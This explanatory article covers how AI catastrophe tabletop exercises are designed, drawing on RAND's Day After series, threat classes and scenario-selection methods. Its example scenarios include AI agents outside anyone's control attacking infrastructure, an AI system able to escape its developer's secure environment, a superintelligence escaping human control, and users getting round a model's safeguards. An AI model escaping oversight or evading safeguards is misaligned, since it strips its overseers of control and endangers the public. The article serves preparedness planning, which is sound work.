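# Designing AI catastrophe exercises: separate scenarios for cyber, biological, authoritarian and terrorist threats

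## What is an AI catastrophe exercise, and what does its scenario do?

An AI catastrophe exercise is a rehearsal in which officials, experts or company staff respond to an invented disaster that artificial intelligence (AI) has caused or made worse. It can consist entirely of discussion, in which someone briefs a group on a crisis and the group works out what it would do. Governments, research institutes and AI companies hold such exercises, though much of the published record comes from the RAND Corporation, an American policy research organisation with long ties to defence planning.

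The argument for holding these exercises rests on a guess about how governments will behave. In *Infinite Potential*, an account of four RAND exercises, Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues (2025) argue that the United States will probably make most of its AI policy in response to particular crises, because the effects of advanced AI are potentially so large and their form is so uncertain. If so, the remaining way to prepare is contingency planning, and an exercise is an inexpensive way to discover which contingencies nobody has planned for.

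### Terms, and two purposes

A tabletop exercise is a facilitated discussion in which participants, usually in assigned roles, decide how to respond to an invented crisis. The scenario is the set of invented events, actors and background facts that the organisers give them. In each turn, participants hear a briefing, discuss it and decide what to do, and then the story moves on. New information that reaches them during play, such as an intelligence report or a news story, is called an inject. The facilitator runs the discussion and presses people to decide, sometimes while playing a role in the story. Software can do some of the facilitator's work. *Rehearsing the Future*, a post on the forum LessWrong, presents a simulation in which an AI program generates the story and controls the other characters. Afterwards the organisers write an after-action report, which covers what participants did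 and what the organisers conclude from it.

A wargame, in the older military sense, has opposing sides, and rules or an umpire decide what happens when their moves conflict. A tabletop exercise often has a single team, and the adversary appears only in the briefing. Usage is loose, and RAND has called the same events both exercises and games. *Intelligence Rising*, a role-playing game developed partly at Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER), falls between the two. Players act as governments or technology companies in a race towards advanced AI, and the designers later added victory conditions.

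An exercise's purpose matters more than its name. A power company with an emergency plan can hold an exercise to test that plan. The organisers pick a scenario that strains it, watch whether staff follow it, and note where it fails. They judge success against the plan. Without a plan there is no such standard, and the exercise instead explores the problem by showing which facts people ask for, where they disagree, and what they need but don't have. RAND's AI exercises are exploratory in this way. Smith and colleagues argue that gaming suits problems whose important factors and relationships nobody yet understands, because participants' choices help researchers see how those factors are connected. That claim is modest and should stay so, because agreement among a dozen participants shows what they would recommend but doesn't show whether the response would have worked.

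One purpose can lead to the other. Smith and colleagues suggest that participants in later runs might be asked to criticise a ready-made playbook (a response plan, written before a crisis, that sets out who acts, with what authority and in what order).

### The "Day After" format

RAND's "Day After" exercises are the standard example. The current series concerns artificial general intelligence (AGI), a hypothetical technology. Definitions vary, but AGI often means AI that can do every intellectual task at least as well as a human. RAND runs the series on a platform called Infinite Potential, which is also the main title of the after-action reports.

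Each exercise brings together 10 to 16 people for two hours, with no preparation. RAND keeps it this light so that it can repeat each scenario with many audiences, reasoning that nobody knows in advance whose experience will be relevant. In the version that Smith and colleagues describe, the group acts as the Principals Committee of the National Security Council, the cabinet-level body that prepares advice for the American president. The facilitator plays the National Security Advisor, who has called the meeting. Each participant represents a department's interests but need not imitate anyone who has held the post. Other groups play no roles and draw on their own experience.

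In turn 1, a subject-matter expert briefs the group on intelligence reports and public information about an unfolding crisis, and answers questions. The facilitator then leads a discussion of objectives, options and likely consequences, and the group works towards a recommendation for the president. In turn 2, the crisis usually gets worse, though sometimes it just takes an unexpected direction. The group hears a second briefing and repeats the discussion, then the facilitator asks them to reconsider their first-turn advice given what they now know. Some runs add backcasting, in which participants reason backwards from the disaster to what someone could have done earlier to prevent or soften it.

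Note-takers listen for key issues, which are the judgments the group's decisions depend on; capabilities, which are things a government must be able to do, such as trace an attack; and playbooks. They record both what participants ask for and what the discussion implies they would need, and RAND's analysts then compare notes across runs of the same scenario. Some of the needs that an after-action report attributes to participants are therefore analysts' inferences. For *Infinite Potential*, RAND's 2026 report on economic and societal impacts, which covers 26 games, researchers used an internal AI tool to synthesise the notes and then checked the result. *Intelligence Rising* instead uses surveys of players before and after the game, along with observation and the facilitator's own assessment.

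Who plays also matters. According to the participant counts from Smith and colleagues' four runs, 17 of the 50 players were current or former US government officials and 33 were analysts from RAND or elsewhere. All 11 players in the fourth run came from government, but only one of the 12 in the third did, and nine of the others were junior analysts. Junior analysts playing cabinet members may well produce good ideas, but their discussion is weaker evidence of what a cabinet would do.

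### Where the format came from

The method is about three decades old. *Strategic Information Warfare* (Molander, Riddile and Wilson, 1996) reports on a "Day After" exercise that RAND ran six times between January and June 1995. RAND had already used the method to study nuclear proliferation and ways of countering it. The 1995 exercise examined what an enemy might do to the United States through its computer networks. Senior national security officials and people from the telecommunications and information systems industries worked through a scenario in which the United States and its allies fought Iran around the year 2000, with Saudi Arabia under threat.

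The exercise resembles the AI exercises in more than name. Its subject was new and technically hard for the decision-makers, and there was no agreed strategy. Molander and colleagues revised the exercise between runs, as Smith and colleagues did on a smaller scale in 2025. Molander's team looked for a consensus on how serious the threat was and found none. They did observe that participants almost always came to see the problem as harder during the exercise, as the researchers themselves had. This could be because close study reveals real difficulties. It could equally be because several hours in a vivid crisis would have that effect on anyone, and the exercise could not show which explanation was right.

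### What the designers settle beforehand

Before an AI catastrophe exercise begins, its designers make a number of decisions, starting with who causes the crisis. In RAND's scenario Robot Insurgency, the subject of the report by Smith and colleagues, participants learn in turn 1 of a huge cyberattack on vehicles, robots, drones, and water and power systems that has killed 26 people in Los Angeles. At that point nobody knows who did it. One game week later, the designers tell the players that AI agents outside anyone's control were responsible.

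Designers also choose what participants know and when. Withholding the culprit's identity in Robot Insurgency made attribution, or establishing who or what caused an attack, a central concern of the first turn. *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) describes another scenario, Two Moonshots, in which participants first read intelligence that the Chinese Communist Party had decided to spend $200 billion on reaching AGI within 12 months. Then a leading American company claimed to have crossed the AGI threshold itself and asked for government support. Participants knew who the actors were but not whether their technical claims were true, so they wanted better ways to judge such claims.

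The exercise also supplies some of the options. In the Day After format, participants discuss courses of action that their fictional staffs present to them. They can propose others, but the options presented tend to influence them. In the 1995 exercise, for example, RAND's team presented players with the idea of a "minimum essential information infrastructure", a core of systems, rules and incentives that would keep the country functioning under attack. Participants found it very attractive, though they were unsure how anyone would build it, and Molander and colleagues later recommended a feasibility study. It may have been an excellent idea, but it is unclear how many players would have thought of it unprompted.

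The designers also set the interval between turns (a week in Robot Insurgency) and the date of the crisis, which in RAND's series falls 12 to 18 months ahead. Smith and colleagues say they chose a near date because AI improves so quickly. Yet they also tell participants to assume that technology, geopolitics and known vulnerabilities will look much as they do today, unless the scenario specifies otherwise, which is slightly at odds with that reasoning. The assumption keeps a two-hour meeting from turning into an argument about forecasts, but it also excludes any defences that someone might build in the meantime.

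These settings can be changed. Smith and colleagues at RAND propose future runs of Robot Insurgency in which players can trace the attack quickly, or in which infrastructure has been better protected, to see how much each would help. That would make the exercise more like an experiment, in which one condition changes and the rest stay the same.

An exercise scenario therefore stops deliberately where the participants' decisions begin. The word "scenario" also covers written forecasts that continue to an ending. *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) describes how superhuman AI might arrive and has two complete endings. It isn't played as an exercise, though Kokotajlo and colleagues say wargames helped inform it.

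### Who runs them now

RAND is the most visible organiser of these exercises. Rich Girven, writing in the RAND centre's newsletter, once counted 52 runs of nine scenarios over the previous year and more than 1,400 player-hours, which works out at 13 or 14 people per run. RAND's web page for the unit in charge, *Center for the Geopolitics of AGI*, now reports hundreds of simulations. Their subjects extend well beyond a one-day crisis in Washington. RAND's *Infinite Potential* report on loss of control draws on 26 games played between June 2025 and February 2026 across five scenarios, one of them about energy on the Korean peninsula, and its *Infinite Potential* report on Europe covers 17 games. The reports' totals can't simply be added together, because one scenario, Business and Civil Society, appears in both the loss-of-control report and the economic one. RAND's own income and philanthropic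 gifts fund the centre. Donors to the Robot Insurgency work included Jaan Tallinn, Longview and Open Philanthropy, all known for funding work on AI risk. RAND states that donors have no influence over its findings.

Less is publicly known about the exercises governments run. In June 2024 the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) held a tabletop exercise at Microsoft's offices in Reston, Virginia, on an AI security incident. Axios' *Microsoft, OpenAI, Nvidia join feds for first AI attack simulation* (2024) reports that CISA did not disclose what the incident was, and that this is standard practice. If so, the public record will lean towards research institutes' exercises, however many governments hold in private. Officials also take part in exercises run by others. RAND's 2025 players included serving staff from several departments, among them political appointees and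 military officers.

AI companies also run their own catastrophe exercises. Curi (2026), in *AI companies plot "day after" scenarios for public revolt*, reported for Axios in October that top executives at Anthropic, OpenAI and other firms were privately preparing for the public and political backlash that would follow a catastrophic AI event. They thought the most likely trigger was a cyberattack that cut off banking, the internet or even power and water. According to Curi, the planners assumed that Democrats would gain ground in the midterm elections and move fast to shut AI down, and much of the work consisted of educating members of Congress before that happened. OpenAI confirmed that its teams hold "preparedness exercises" on a range of scenarios and said it does not regard these as inevitable. Anthropic declined to comment. OpenAI named no scenario and reported no results in its statement,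 so outsiders cannot compare these exercises with RAND's, or tell how far they prepare a company to limit harm and how far to limit blame.

### Four threat classes

Planners sort the catastrophes they rehearse into threat classes. In a cyber catastrophe, people using AI, or AI agents acting on their own, disable or take over the computer systems that a society depends on. In a biological catastrophe, AI helps someone make or release a dangerous pathogen. This added ability to cause harm is called uplift, and *Infinite Potential* (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026) reports on a scenario of this kind, named Viral Uplift. In an authoritarian catastrophe, a leader, faction, state or company uses AI to seize power or to make its hold on power impossible to challenge. In a terrorist catastrophe, a non-state group uses AI to plan or carry out violence for political or ideological ends.

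"Cyber" and "biological" name the means of attack, "terrorist" names a kind of attacker, and "authoritarian" names an aim, so a single plot can belong to more than one class. For example, players in Robot Insurgency considered terrorists among the suspects for the cyberattack. RAND's *Infinite Potential* report on its Societal Warfare games describes an even more mixed case, in which China runs an influence campaign that exploits Americans' grievances about AI and then escalates to physical attacks on AI infrastructure.

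## Why write separate scenarios, and how many does each threat need?

Planners often write a separate scenario for each threat class, even though one storyline can fit several, largely because different people have to respond. In an outbreak, doctors and public health laboratories examine patients and samples, and health authorities can order people into quarantine. After an attack on the power grid, utilities, software companies and security agencies examine computer logs, often on privately owned networks. Police investigating a terrorist attack need evidence that will stand up in court. If an official is using AI to seize power, the people who must act may be judges, legislators and army officers, and some of those who would normally run the response may be part of the plot.

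A scenario about one threat brings together the people who would respond to it and lets them practise using powers they actually have. *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* (Mengesha, Collins and colleagues, 2026) recommends that governments name a lead institution for each class of AI crisis in advance. An exercise limited to one class is an obvious way to check whether the government chose the right institution.

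Crises also run at different speeds. People infected with a pathogen may feel well for days, so a week between turns makes sense in a biological scenario, but a cyberattack might be over within that week. A designer who puts both into one scenario has to choose a time between turns that suits one of them badly.

Separate scenarios also help organisers work out why participants responded as they did. Suppose a single story contains both an outbreak and a power cut, and participants are slow to close the airports. The laboratories may have been unable to identify the pathogen, the power cut may have delayed their results, or nobody may have known who had the authority to close an airport. After one run with a dozen people, the organisers cannot tell which explanation is right. Leaving out the power cut removes one of them. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic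 AI Risks* (Chin, 2025) makes a similar argument for tracing each risk step by step from its source to the final harm, because doing so shows where someone could interrupt that chain.

### The case for combining them

Real crises cross these divisions. Mengesha and colleagues point to the United Kingdom, where pandemic influenza topped the national risk register from 2008 to 2020. Planners did not anticipate that people without symptoms would spread Covid-19, and an official review later recommended planning for a wider range of scenarios and paying closer attention to how risks depend on one another. Only the second recommendation is an argument against separate scenarios. Influenza and Covid-19 are both biological threats, so the failure to foresee symptomless spread is a reason to write more biological scenarios, whether or not Britain had run separate exercises.

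The connections between agencies are a better reason to combine threats. A health ministry rehearsing an outbreak by itself has to assume that the electricity and phones work, and an energy ministry rehearsing a cyberattack assumes that its engineers are not ill. Both could do well in their own exercises and still fail in a crisis that involved both. In *AI Emergency Preparedness*, an assessment of how well the American federal government could detect and respond to AI threats, Wasil, Smith and colleagues (2024) warn that such threats could cascade across departments' traditional boundaries. They want the government to settle beforehand which agency is responsible for what. Mengesha and colleagues, citing the policy institute Chatham House, add that officials built the networks for responding to the 2007–08 financial crisis, the WannaCry ransomware attack and Covid-19 only during those crises.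 A combined exercise would at least introduce people to each other beforehand, even if its organisers could not say afterwards exactly what had gone wrong.

The arguments for separate and combined scenarios both rest on reasoning about how exercises work, not on a trial. A trial would be simple in principle. Organisers could give some groups two separate scenarios and similar groups one combined scenario, then have all of them face the same new crisis. Without a trial, it probably makes sense to run the separate exercises first and then a combined exercise that reuses their scenarios. Organisers would then know how each agency performs alone, and could look for the causes of any new failure in the connections between agencies.

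### Four classes that are not of one kind

The four classes are defined by different criteria, so one crisis can belong to several of them, which makes it hard to decide who should take charge. For example, an extremist movement could use AI to help make a pathogen, release it, and exploit the emergency to install a leader who cancels elections. That crisis would be biological by its means, terrorist by its perpetrators and their motive, and authoritarian by its outcome. Health officials, the police and the courts would all have a claim to lead. If the movement had launched a cyberattack on the power supply instead, the crisis would be cyber rather than biological, but still terrorist and authoritarian.

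Responders can also apply some labels sooner than others. They can often see the means of attack within hours or days, but identifying the perpetrator takes longer, and the political outcome may be unclear for months. Telling participants that they are about to play a terrorism scenario therefore reveals an attribution they would otherwise have to work out. If attribution matters in the exercise, designers would do better to invite people to "an outbreak" and keep the threat class in their own notes.

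Chin calls the existing ways of sorting catastrophic AI risks "fairly subjective", and describes six such risks along seven dimensions instead:

- whether anyone intends the harm
- whether it comes from an AI system succeeding at something or failing at it
- whether humans, AI systems or both act
- whether one agent is involved or several interact
- whether causes follow one another in a line or feed back on each other
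- whether the harm spreads beyond those directly involved
- whether it is a direct effect or a knock-on effect

This is more orderly than four labels, but it still takes judgment. Chin codes chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks as mainly harming the people and organisations directly involved, which fits contagious diseases poorly because they can spread to others.

The four classes are still a reasonable starting point for exercises because they roughly match how governments divide up work. They are less useful for checking whether a set of scenarios is complete.

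### What the four leave out

The most serious gap in the four classes is a crisis in which AI systems act outside anyone's control. Such a crisis has no attacker, though it may seem to have one for some time. A planner who used only the four classes would file RAND's Robot Insurgency under cyber and might well add a human culprit out of habit.

Wasil and colleagues and Mengesha and colleagues both include loss of control, though their sets differ in other ways.

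| Threat | Wasil and colleagues | Mengesha and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Cyber | A foreign actor steals a powerful AI system | A class of its own |
| Biological | Users get round a public model's safeguards to develop biological weapons | A class of its own |
| Authoritarian | None | A class of its own, "power concentration" |
| Terrorist | None | None |
| Loss of control | An AI system becomes capable of escaping human control | A class of its own |

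Wasil and colleagues work through each of their three threats on paper, rather than in a staged exercise, in five steps: name the threat, describe a plausible scenario, explain how the government could detect it, explain how the government could respond to or prevent it, and list the gaps. In their loss-of-control scenario, a company has an AI system that speeds up its research roughly tenfold. Its safety teams fear that the system may soon be able to break out of the company's secure research space, but the company keeps using it because it expects a less careful competitor to overtake it otherwise. Some employees are worried about national security and would make valuable informants, but they don't know whom in government to contact. The method should find gaps like this one, which would be easy to miss in a scenario that began after the AI system had escaped.

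For cybersecurity, Wasil and colleagues examine the theft of a model's weights, the numerical parameters that anyone who has them can use to run the system. AI is the target in that case, whereas planners usually imagine a cyber catastrophe in which AI is the weapon. Two exercises could both be labelled "cyber" and share almost no participants or decisions. Mengesha and colleagues say that the assessment by Wasil and colleagues covers one class in depth and omits the rest, which understates the scope of a paper with scenarios on three threats.

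Neither team treats terrorism as a separate threat. Mengesha and colleagues are wary of letting it dominate because 12 of the 15 scenarios in an older American planning set concerned terrorism, which skewed the list of capabilities that planners derived from the set. In their scheme, a terrorist attack is one combination of features within the biological or cyber class. This keeps the scheme simple but leaves out traits particular to terrorists, such as their wish for publicity or their choice of symbolic targets. Planners who think these traits would change the response have a reason to keep terrorism as a fourth class.

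None of these sets includes slow harms. Mengesha and colleagues preferred, where possible, classes with clear trigger events or tangible harms, because these make it easier to identify when a crisis begins and where someone could intervene. Chin includes a gradual loss of control, along with environmental and geopolitical risks. Such a loss would be hard to play in two hours, because no single event would prompt the National Security Advisor to call the meeting.

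### Eight combinations per class

Within each class, a planner still has to decide which scenarios to write. Mengesha and colleagues aim for scenarios that differ from each other as much as possible, in ways the team has declared beforehand, instead of picking the likeliest scenario or the one everybody is already discussing. They argue that nobody can estimate the likelihoods well enough. Their method starts from six possible axes, each with two values.

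| Axis | What it records | Values | Classes that use it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concentration | How concentrated access to the AI capability, or its deployment, is | Concentrated or diffuse | Loss of control, biological, cyber |
| Harm type | Whether the harm is tangible | Tangible or intangible | Loss of control |
| Recursive self-improvement | Whether AI has begun to improve itself | Yes or no | Loss of control |
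| Autonomy | Whether a human must approve the decisive action | Human-gated or autonomous | Power concentration, cyber |
| Intent | Whether some actor deliberately aims at the outcome | Intended or unintended | Power concentration, biological, cyber |
| Legitimacy | Whether the actor has authority to use the AI capability for this purpose | Legitimate or illegitimate | Power concentration, biological |

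Each threat class has three axes with two possible values each, which gives eight combinations. The team looks for a scenario for each combination. If several scenarios fit the same one, the team prefers the most severe. Severity has three levels: systemic or national, global catastrophic, and existential.

The axes for the biological class are intent, legitimacy and concentration. Mengesha and colleagues do not list their biological scenarios, so the eight lines below illustrate the combinations and are not taken from their library.

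1. *Intended, legitimate, concentrated.* A government orders its own weapons scientists to use a restricted AI model to develop a pathogen, then attacks an enemy with it.
2. *Intended, legitimate, diffuse.* Several governments authorise similar programmes using models that anyone can download, and one of them attacks.
3. *Intended, illegitimate, concentrated.* An employee with access to a restricted model secretly uses it to help prepare an attack.
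4. *Intended, illegitimate, diffuse.* A terrorist group uses an open-weight model to help prepare an attack.
5. *Unintended, legitimate, concentrated.* A licensed laboratory with privileged access to a powerful model creates a pathogen for vaccine research, and it escapes.
6. *Unintended, legitimate, diffuse.* Thousands of laboratories use widely available AI tools for approved work, and an accident at one of them starts an outbreak.
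7. *Unintended, illegitimate, concentrated.* Researchers use a restricted model for a project that nobody approved, and a dangerous organism gets out.
8. *Unintended, illegitimate, diffuse.* Amateurs follow an open-weight model's advice in an unlicensed experiment and infect their neighbours by accident.

Half of these have no attacker. A planner who started from the word "bioterrorism" would probably write only the fourth and possibly the third. The accidents also need different responses. The laboratory in the fifth line has records and strong reason to share them quickly, unless its managers are too afraid of the consequences. The amateurs in the eighth may not know that they caused anything.

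Some combinations are hard to fill plausibly. Almost every state has renounced biological weapons by treaty, so the first two lines are "legitimate" only in the sense that the scientists' own government told them to do the work. Filling such a combination is useful if it produces a scenario that nobody would otherwise have considered, but it can also produce one that no participant believes.

The method's weak point is the choice of axes. There are 20 ways to pick three of the six axes, and Mengesha and colleagues do not explain why they picked the three they did for each class. Other axes are also possible. A public health official might think it matters far more whether a disease spreads from person to person than whether the people who made it had permission, yet the method would allow all eight scenarios to involve a contagious disease. Mengesha and colleagues concede that a different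 team would draw a different set. They claim that the method makes its bias explicit, but it can't do so for axes they didn't think of.

Preferring more severe scenarios introduces another bias. It suits a test of what a government would need in the worst case, but it tends to remove smaller, more ambiguous events, in which the hard decision is whether to treat the event as a crisis at all. It is unclear how this rule worked for cyber, because the team did not code the severity of those scenarios.

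Four classes of eight should make 32 scenarios, but Mengesha and colleagues give the number as 28 when they estimate the work of a full assessment, and as 29 when they compare their library with the British government's own futures. They explain neither figure. One guess is that some combinations stayed empty. If so, it would matter which ones, since the method is meant to leave none out.

### How many to play

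The number eight comes from the method's use of three axes, and a fourth would have made it 16, so it doesn't show how many scenarios a threat needs. There is still a fairly good case for writing more than one, because in the team's provisional ratings, scenarios differed about as much within a class as between classes.

Writing 32 scenarios takes much less time than playing them. At RAND's pace of 52 runs a year, and nearly six runs per scenario, playing all 32 would take about 185 runs, or three and a half years. By then, the early scenarios would be badly out of date.

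Experimenters who face the same problem often run a carefully chosen half of the combinations. In the list above, numbers 1, 4, 6 and 7 would do. Together they include every pairing of intent with legitimacy, intent with concentration, and legitimacy with concentration exactly once. Four scenarios per class make 16, which would take a little under two years at RAND's pace. The drawback is that the organisers can no longer separate the effect of one axis from the joint effect of the other two. If they care mainly about one axis, they should instead play pairs of scenarios that differ only on that axis. Numbers 3 and 4, for instance, differ on paper only in who can get hold of the AI model, so comparing them would show what participants do differently when the developer cannot cut off access.

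### An incident or a whole world

All the scenarios so far describe incidents that people respond to. Governments also commission scenarios that describe the world in some future year. These have no trigger or single culprit, and participants consider what policies would suit that world.

The Centre for International Governance Innovation (CIGI), a Canadian research institute, and the Privy Council Office, which serves Canada's prime minister and cabinet, held a one-day workshop of this kind in Ottawa on 26 March 2025. Cass-Beggs and da Mota, in *AI National Security Scenarios*, report that about 30 people took part, among them intelligence officials, AI researchers and industry representatives. The organisers began with three variables: how fast AI capabilities grow (five possibilities), whether people can control the resulting systems (two), and how many developers are at the frontier (three).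 That gave 30 combinations for the year 2030, which they cut to five:

- AI progress stalls, but its use spreads.
- AI falls just short of AGI and could leap ahead at any time.
- Two or more rivals control superintelligent systems, meaning AI far beyond human ability.
- A single company or state controls the only superintelligence.
- Superintelligence escapes human control.

The organisers chose five worlds from the 30 combinations by argument rather than by a sampling rule. They favoured extreme worlds because they considered them harder and more neglected, and skipped the stage at which AI equals humans because they expected it to be brief. They called human control of a superintelligence "highly unlikely", but kept worlds that assume it because some companies and policymakers are counting on it. Superintelligence accounts for a fifth of the 30 combinations but three of the five chosen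 worlds. That proportion matters when interpreting the report's claim that AI's future calls for international cooperation.

Participants who considered the stalled world concluded that the spread of existing AI would transform national security without any breakthrough. In the runaway world, they proposed desperate measures such as destroying electronics worldwide, and recognised that these would cause mass starvation. When the United States held the only superintelligence, participants argued about its benefits and named nuclear confrontation as the main risk. When China held it, they identified no benefits, and some called it the worst thing that could happen. Only the owner differed between these two scenarios, so the difference in responses came from what the participants in Ottawa already believed about the two countries.

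The UK Government Office for Science's *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026) also contains five scenarios, but used a more formal process to select them. The original set, created in 2023, started from five uncertainties with two extremes each, which makes 32 combinations. The office checked every outcome against the others and discarded inconsistent combinations, leaving 13. Experts then voted for the five most diverse and informative. The 2026 edition has six uncertainties: AI capability, access to models, security, adoption, job losses and international cooperation. It gives no likelihoods, and it leaves out any policy response by the British government so that officials can test their own responses.

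Mengesha and colleagues also intended their library to hold 32 scenarios, but the matching number is a coincidence of arithmetic. The Government Office for Science discarded implausible combinations, whereas Mengesha and colleagues set out to write a scenario for every combination. Discarding implausible combinations keeps sceptical officials from dismissing the exercise, but it may remove the surprise they most needed to rehearse.

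World scenarios make the four threat classes look rather artificial. In Open Frontier, a British scenario where many companies and countries compete and open-weight models are nearly as good as any others, AI systems run cyber campaigns lasting weeks, rogue systems cause service outages, and malicious actors could exploit the models' scientific abilities. The same few officials would presumably have to deal with all of these threats. But Open Frontier doesn't include a decision that someone must make immediately. The Government Office for Science therefore treats its world scenarios as a common baseline from which policy teams should develop shorter scenarios for their own areas.

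An exercise designer can take the background from a world and the trigger from an incident. For example, the terrorist group with its open-weight model (number 4 in the list above) could be placed in different British worlds. In Slow Burn, AI progress slows and security measures contain most harms, so participants might reasonably rely on existing defences. In Open Frontier, attackers generally outpace defenders, so the same plan could fail. Mengesha and colleagues made a first, rough check of their library against the five British worlds and judged that every scenario could occur in at least two of them. Most fitted Take-Off, where AI outperforms experts at nearly everything, better than Slow Burn. A government that expects slow progress should therefore be wary of treating the library as a fair sample of its problems.

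Every scenario assumes some state of the world, even if its designers don't specify one. RAND's default is today's world, which is probably right for a crisis a year away, but a playbook drawn from the exercise has then been tested only against present conditions.

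## How is a single scenario written?

Planners who follow official American guidance agree on an exercise's objectives first and then choose events that will test them. That guidance is the *Homeland Security Exercise and Evaluation Program* (HSEEP, 2020), which FEMA, the federal emergency agency, publishes for exercises on emergencies of every kind. The 2020 edition is still in use. In a June notice in the Federal Register (2026), FEMA proposed to keep collecting the standard forms that accompany it, and estimated that state, local and tribal governments would submit 471 a year, each taking about 31 hours to complete.

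### The decision and the roles

HSEEP's sample objective is that staff in "Central City" should send a public alert about a chemical spill within 15 minutes, as the city's emergency plan requires, which an evaluator can check with a stopwatch. Where no plan exists, as with most AI catastrophes, the designer can start from a decision that somebody would have to make. Smith and colleagues wanted to know how the United States should prepare for and respond to huge cyberattacks by AI agents, whether a state controlled the agents or nobody did. The attack in Robot Insurgency therefore had to look as if it could be either, which explains much of the plot.

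A decision is worth testing if sensible people could choose either option given the facts they will have. "Should the cabinet order a developer to switch off its model tonight?" is a decision, while "How should the government respond to AI in hospitals?" is only a topic. Commercial designers also start with the purpose of the exercise. Howard Foard, who directs wargaming at the consultancy Booz Allen, told Billy Hurley of IT Brew that he asks clients why they want an exercise before planning one. Brian Donohue, a security researcher, told Hurley that organisers end up playing "infosec Dungeons and Dragons" if they don't have a clear aim.

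The decision determines which roles the scenario needs. They include someone who can order it, someone who can block it, and others who hold information that both need. Smith and colleagues built their guest list from offices already engaged in AI policy, then added agencies with wider national security duties. That approach finds people with an interest in the problem, who may not have legal power over it. *Violet Teaming in Practice* (Batalis, Connors and colleagues, 2026) shows why this matters. At a workshop on AI tools for detecting disease outbreaks, one promising proposal needed legal authority that the agency in the scenario did not have. Policy experts in the room noticed, and the proposal changed.

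Private companies need players too, because a developer's chief executive may be able to end a crisis faster than any minister. A participant playing the executive can bargain and refuse, whereas if the facilitator speaks for the company, it will probably do whatever the designers expected. Other countries also need players when the decision depends on how they react. The exercise in the Institute for Security and Technology's *Responding to the Unknown* (2025) included Chinese roles alongside the CIA and the State Department, and RAND's *Insights from the Development and Play of Tsunami* (2025) describes a game about relations between states as AGI arrives.

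### The cause

If someone is behind the crisis, the designer writes down that actor's goals, resources and limits. Limits are easy to forget. If an attacker has unlimited money, skill and luck, participants have no weakness to exploit, and they may conclude that no response would have worked when the designer just didn't include a weakness. For an accident, the designer writes down what failed, how far the failure can spread and what would stop it.

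The actor also needs a reason to use AI. In one session of a workshop run by Batalis and colleagues, participants playing a well-resourced group planning a biological attack had to decide whether to acquire a particular AI capability. They found that it made their plans slower and more complicated than simpler methods would. They thought it more realistic that someone would tamper with the disease-monitoring system, for example by flooding it with false alarms. A scenario based on the usual fear, that AI would help design a pathogen, would have been less believable.

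### What the AI can do, and how bad things get

The designer next states what AI can do in the scenario and what evidence supports that. Batalis and colleagues used hypothetical AI capabilities but kept them within current technical constraints. Labeling each capability as demonstrated, extrapolated from a trend, or assumed helps participants who doubt it see what it is based on.

Under HSEEP a scenario should be "plausible, realistic, and challenging", and these aims can conflict. A crisis bad enough to challenge a cabinet often needs an unlikely chain of events. Girven describes the goal of RAND's exercises as "not prediction but preparedness", which fairly justifies using an unlikely scenario. But participants still have to find it believable, or they will spend their two hours disputing the premise.

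Scenario writers can make a crisis worse without making the AI more powerful by setting it at a bad time. Betsy Soehren Jones, who leads exercises for energy companies, told Hurley that a utility is weakest during a storm, which is when a hostile state would attack. The same cyberattack does far more damage during a storm, and a storm is a plausible event to include.

Realism may matter less than clear objectives, good facilitation and a good debrief. In *Expert-derived recommendations for designing and facilitating tabletop crisis exercises*, Wallace and colleagues (2025) questioned 16 researchers and professionals over three rounds, and the experts reached consensus on 29 of 40 features of an exercise. They considered objectives, facilitation and the debrief critical, but did not endorse fidelity to real life as essential. This is informed opinion rather than a trial, and Wallace and colleagues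 say that exercise design is difficult to test experimentally. Still, extra preparation time is probably better spent on the debrief than on making a fake intelligence report more realistic.

This also makes it easier to keep dangerous information out. HSEEP scenarios include the technical details needed to depict events accurately, but HSEEP's examples of such details are the date, the time and the resulting damage. A cabinet deciding on a quarantine needs to know how many people are ill and how fast the disease is spreading. Knowing how the attacker made the pathogen would not change its decision, so the designer loses little by leaving the method out. Specialists who rehearse tracing an attack may need more detail, and they can work from a separate document that few people receive.

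Participants can add dangerous information, especially when the organisers ask them to think like attackers. Any harmful idea they have then goes into the notes. HSEEP planners decide how to mark, classify and distribute exercise documents, and those decisions should cover the notes as well as the scenario. Marking every page as part of an exercise also makes a mock news report less likely to circulate as a real one.

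### The date, and what stays as today

RAND's default is to set the crisis 12 to 18 months ahead in an otherwise unchanged world. Participants already know the present, so the designer has to list only the exceptions, especially those the decision depends on, such as a new legal power, a change of government or a public service that has come to rely on AI. If a law now before parliament would let ministers suspend a model, the designer must state whether it has passed. Otherwise some participants will assume that it has.

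### What participants don't know, and when they find out

The designer has to decide what caused the crisis, even if participants never learn the answer. Otherwise, the expert who briefs them will improvise when they ask questions, perhaps inconsistently. For large exercises in which responders actually mobilise, HSEEP provides for a "ground truth" document containing the details that must stay the same, and for an adviser who checks that they do. For a tabletop exercise, a single page of these details is enough.

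Withholding a fact makes sense if real officials would have to decide without it, but hiding something they could learn with one phone call mostly annoys participants.

How much else to specify is harder to judge. Batalis and colleagues found that detailed assumptions and constraints reduced unproductive "what if" debates. In the session on misuse, they left some details open, and groups sometimes lost time arguing over what to focus on. Yet these discussions also produced the most valuable and novel ideas. These are the organisers' impressions of a single workshop, but they suggest it is reasonable to fix the facts that participants would otherwise argue about and leave open the judgments they have come to make.

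The designer writes the injects next. The *HSEEP Situation Manual Template* (2020) offers a simple layout for a turn, with dated and timed events followed by a summary of the key issues. For larger exercises, HSEEP planners also keep a master list that gives each inject's time, sender, recipient, message, expected response and objective. The last two are useful even in a small exercise, because the designer can cut any inject that serves no objective or could not change anyone's decision.

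HSEEP planners also prepare contingency injects, which they use to keep an exercise moving when players fail to take an expected step. These can undermine what the exercise is testing. For example, reminding a cabinet to phone the developer ruins a test of whether it would think to do so. Note-takers should therefore record every prompt.

The Institute for Security and Technology began its exercise with ambiguous intelligence about a possible loss of control at an AI company. It then added signs of foreign interference, followed by infrastructure weaknesses and a possible Chinese AGI. So many developments make it hard to tell which ones changed participants' minds, though a real crisis might well be as confusing.

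Generative AI can help draft a scenario. *Technology-Enhanced Tabletop Exercises for Cybersecurity Education* (2026) reports that it was useful for rewriting emails in a character's voice, producing variants of injects and spotting gaps in a scenario. The paper recommends against using it for decisions that depend on understanding the trainees and what they need to learn.

### Who decides what happens next

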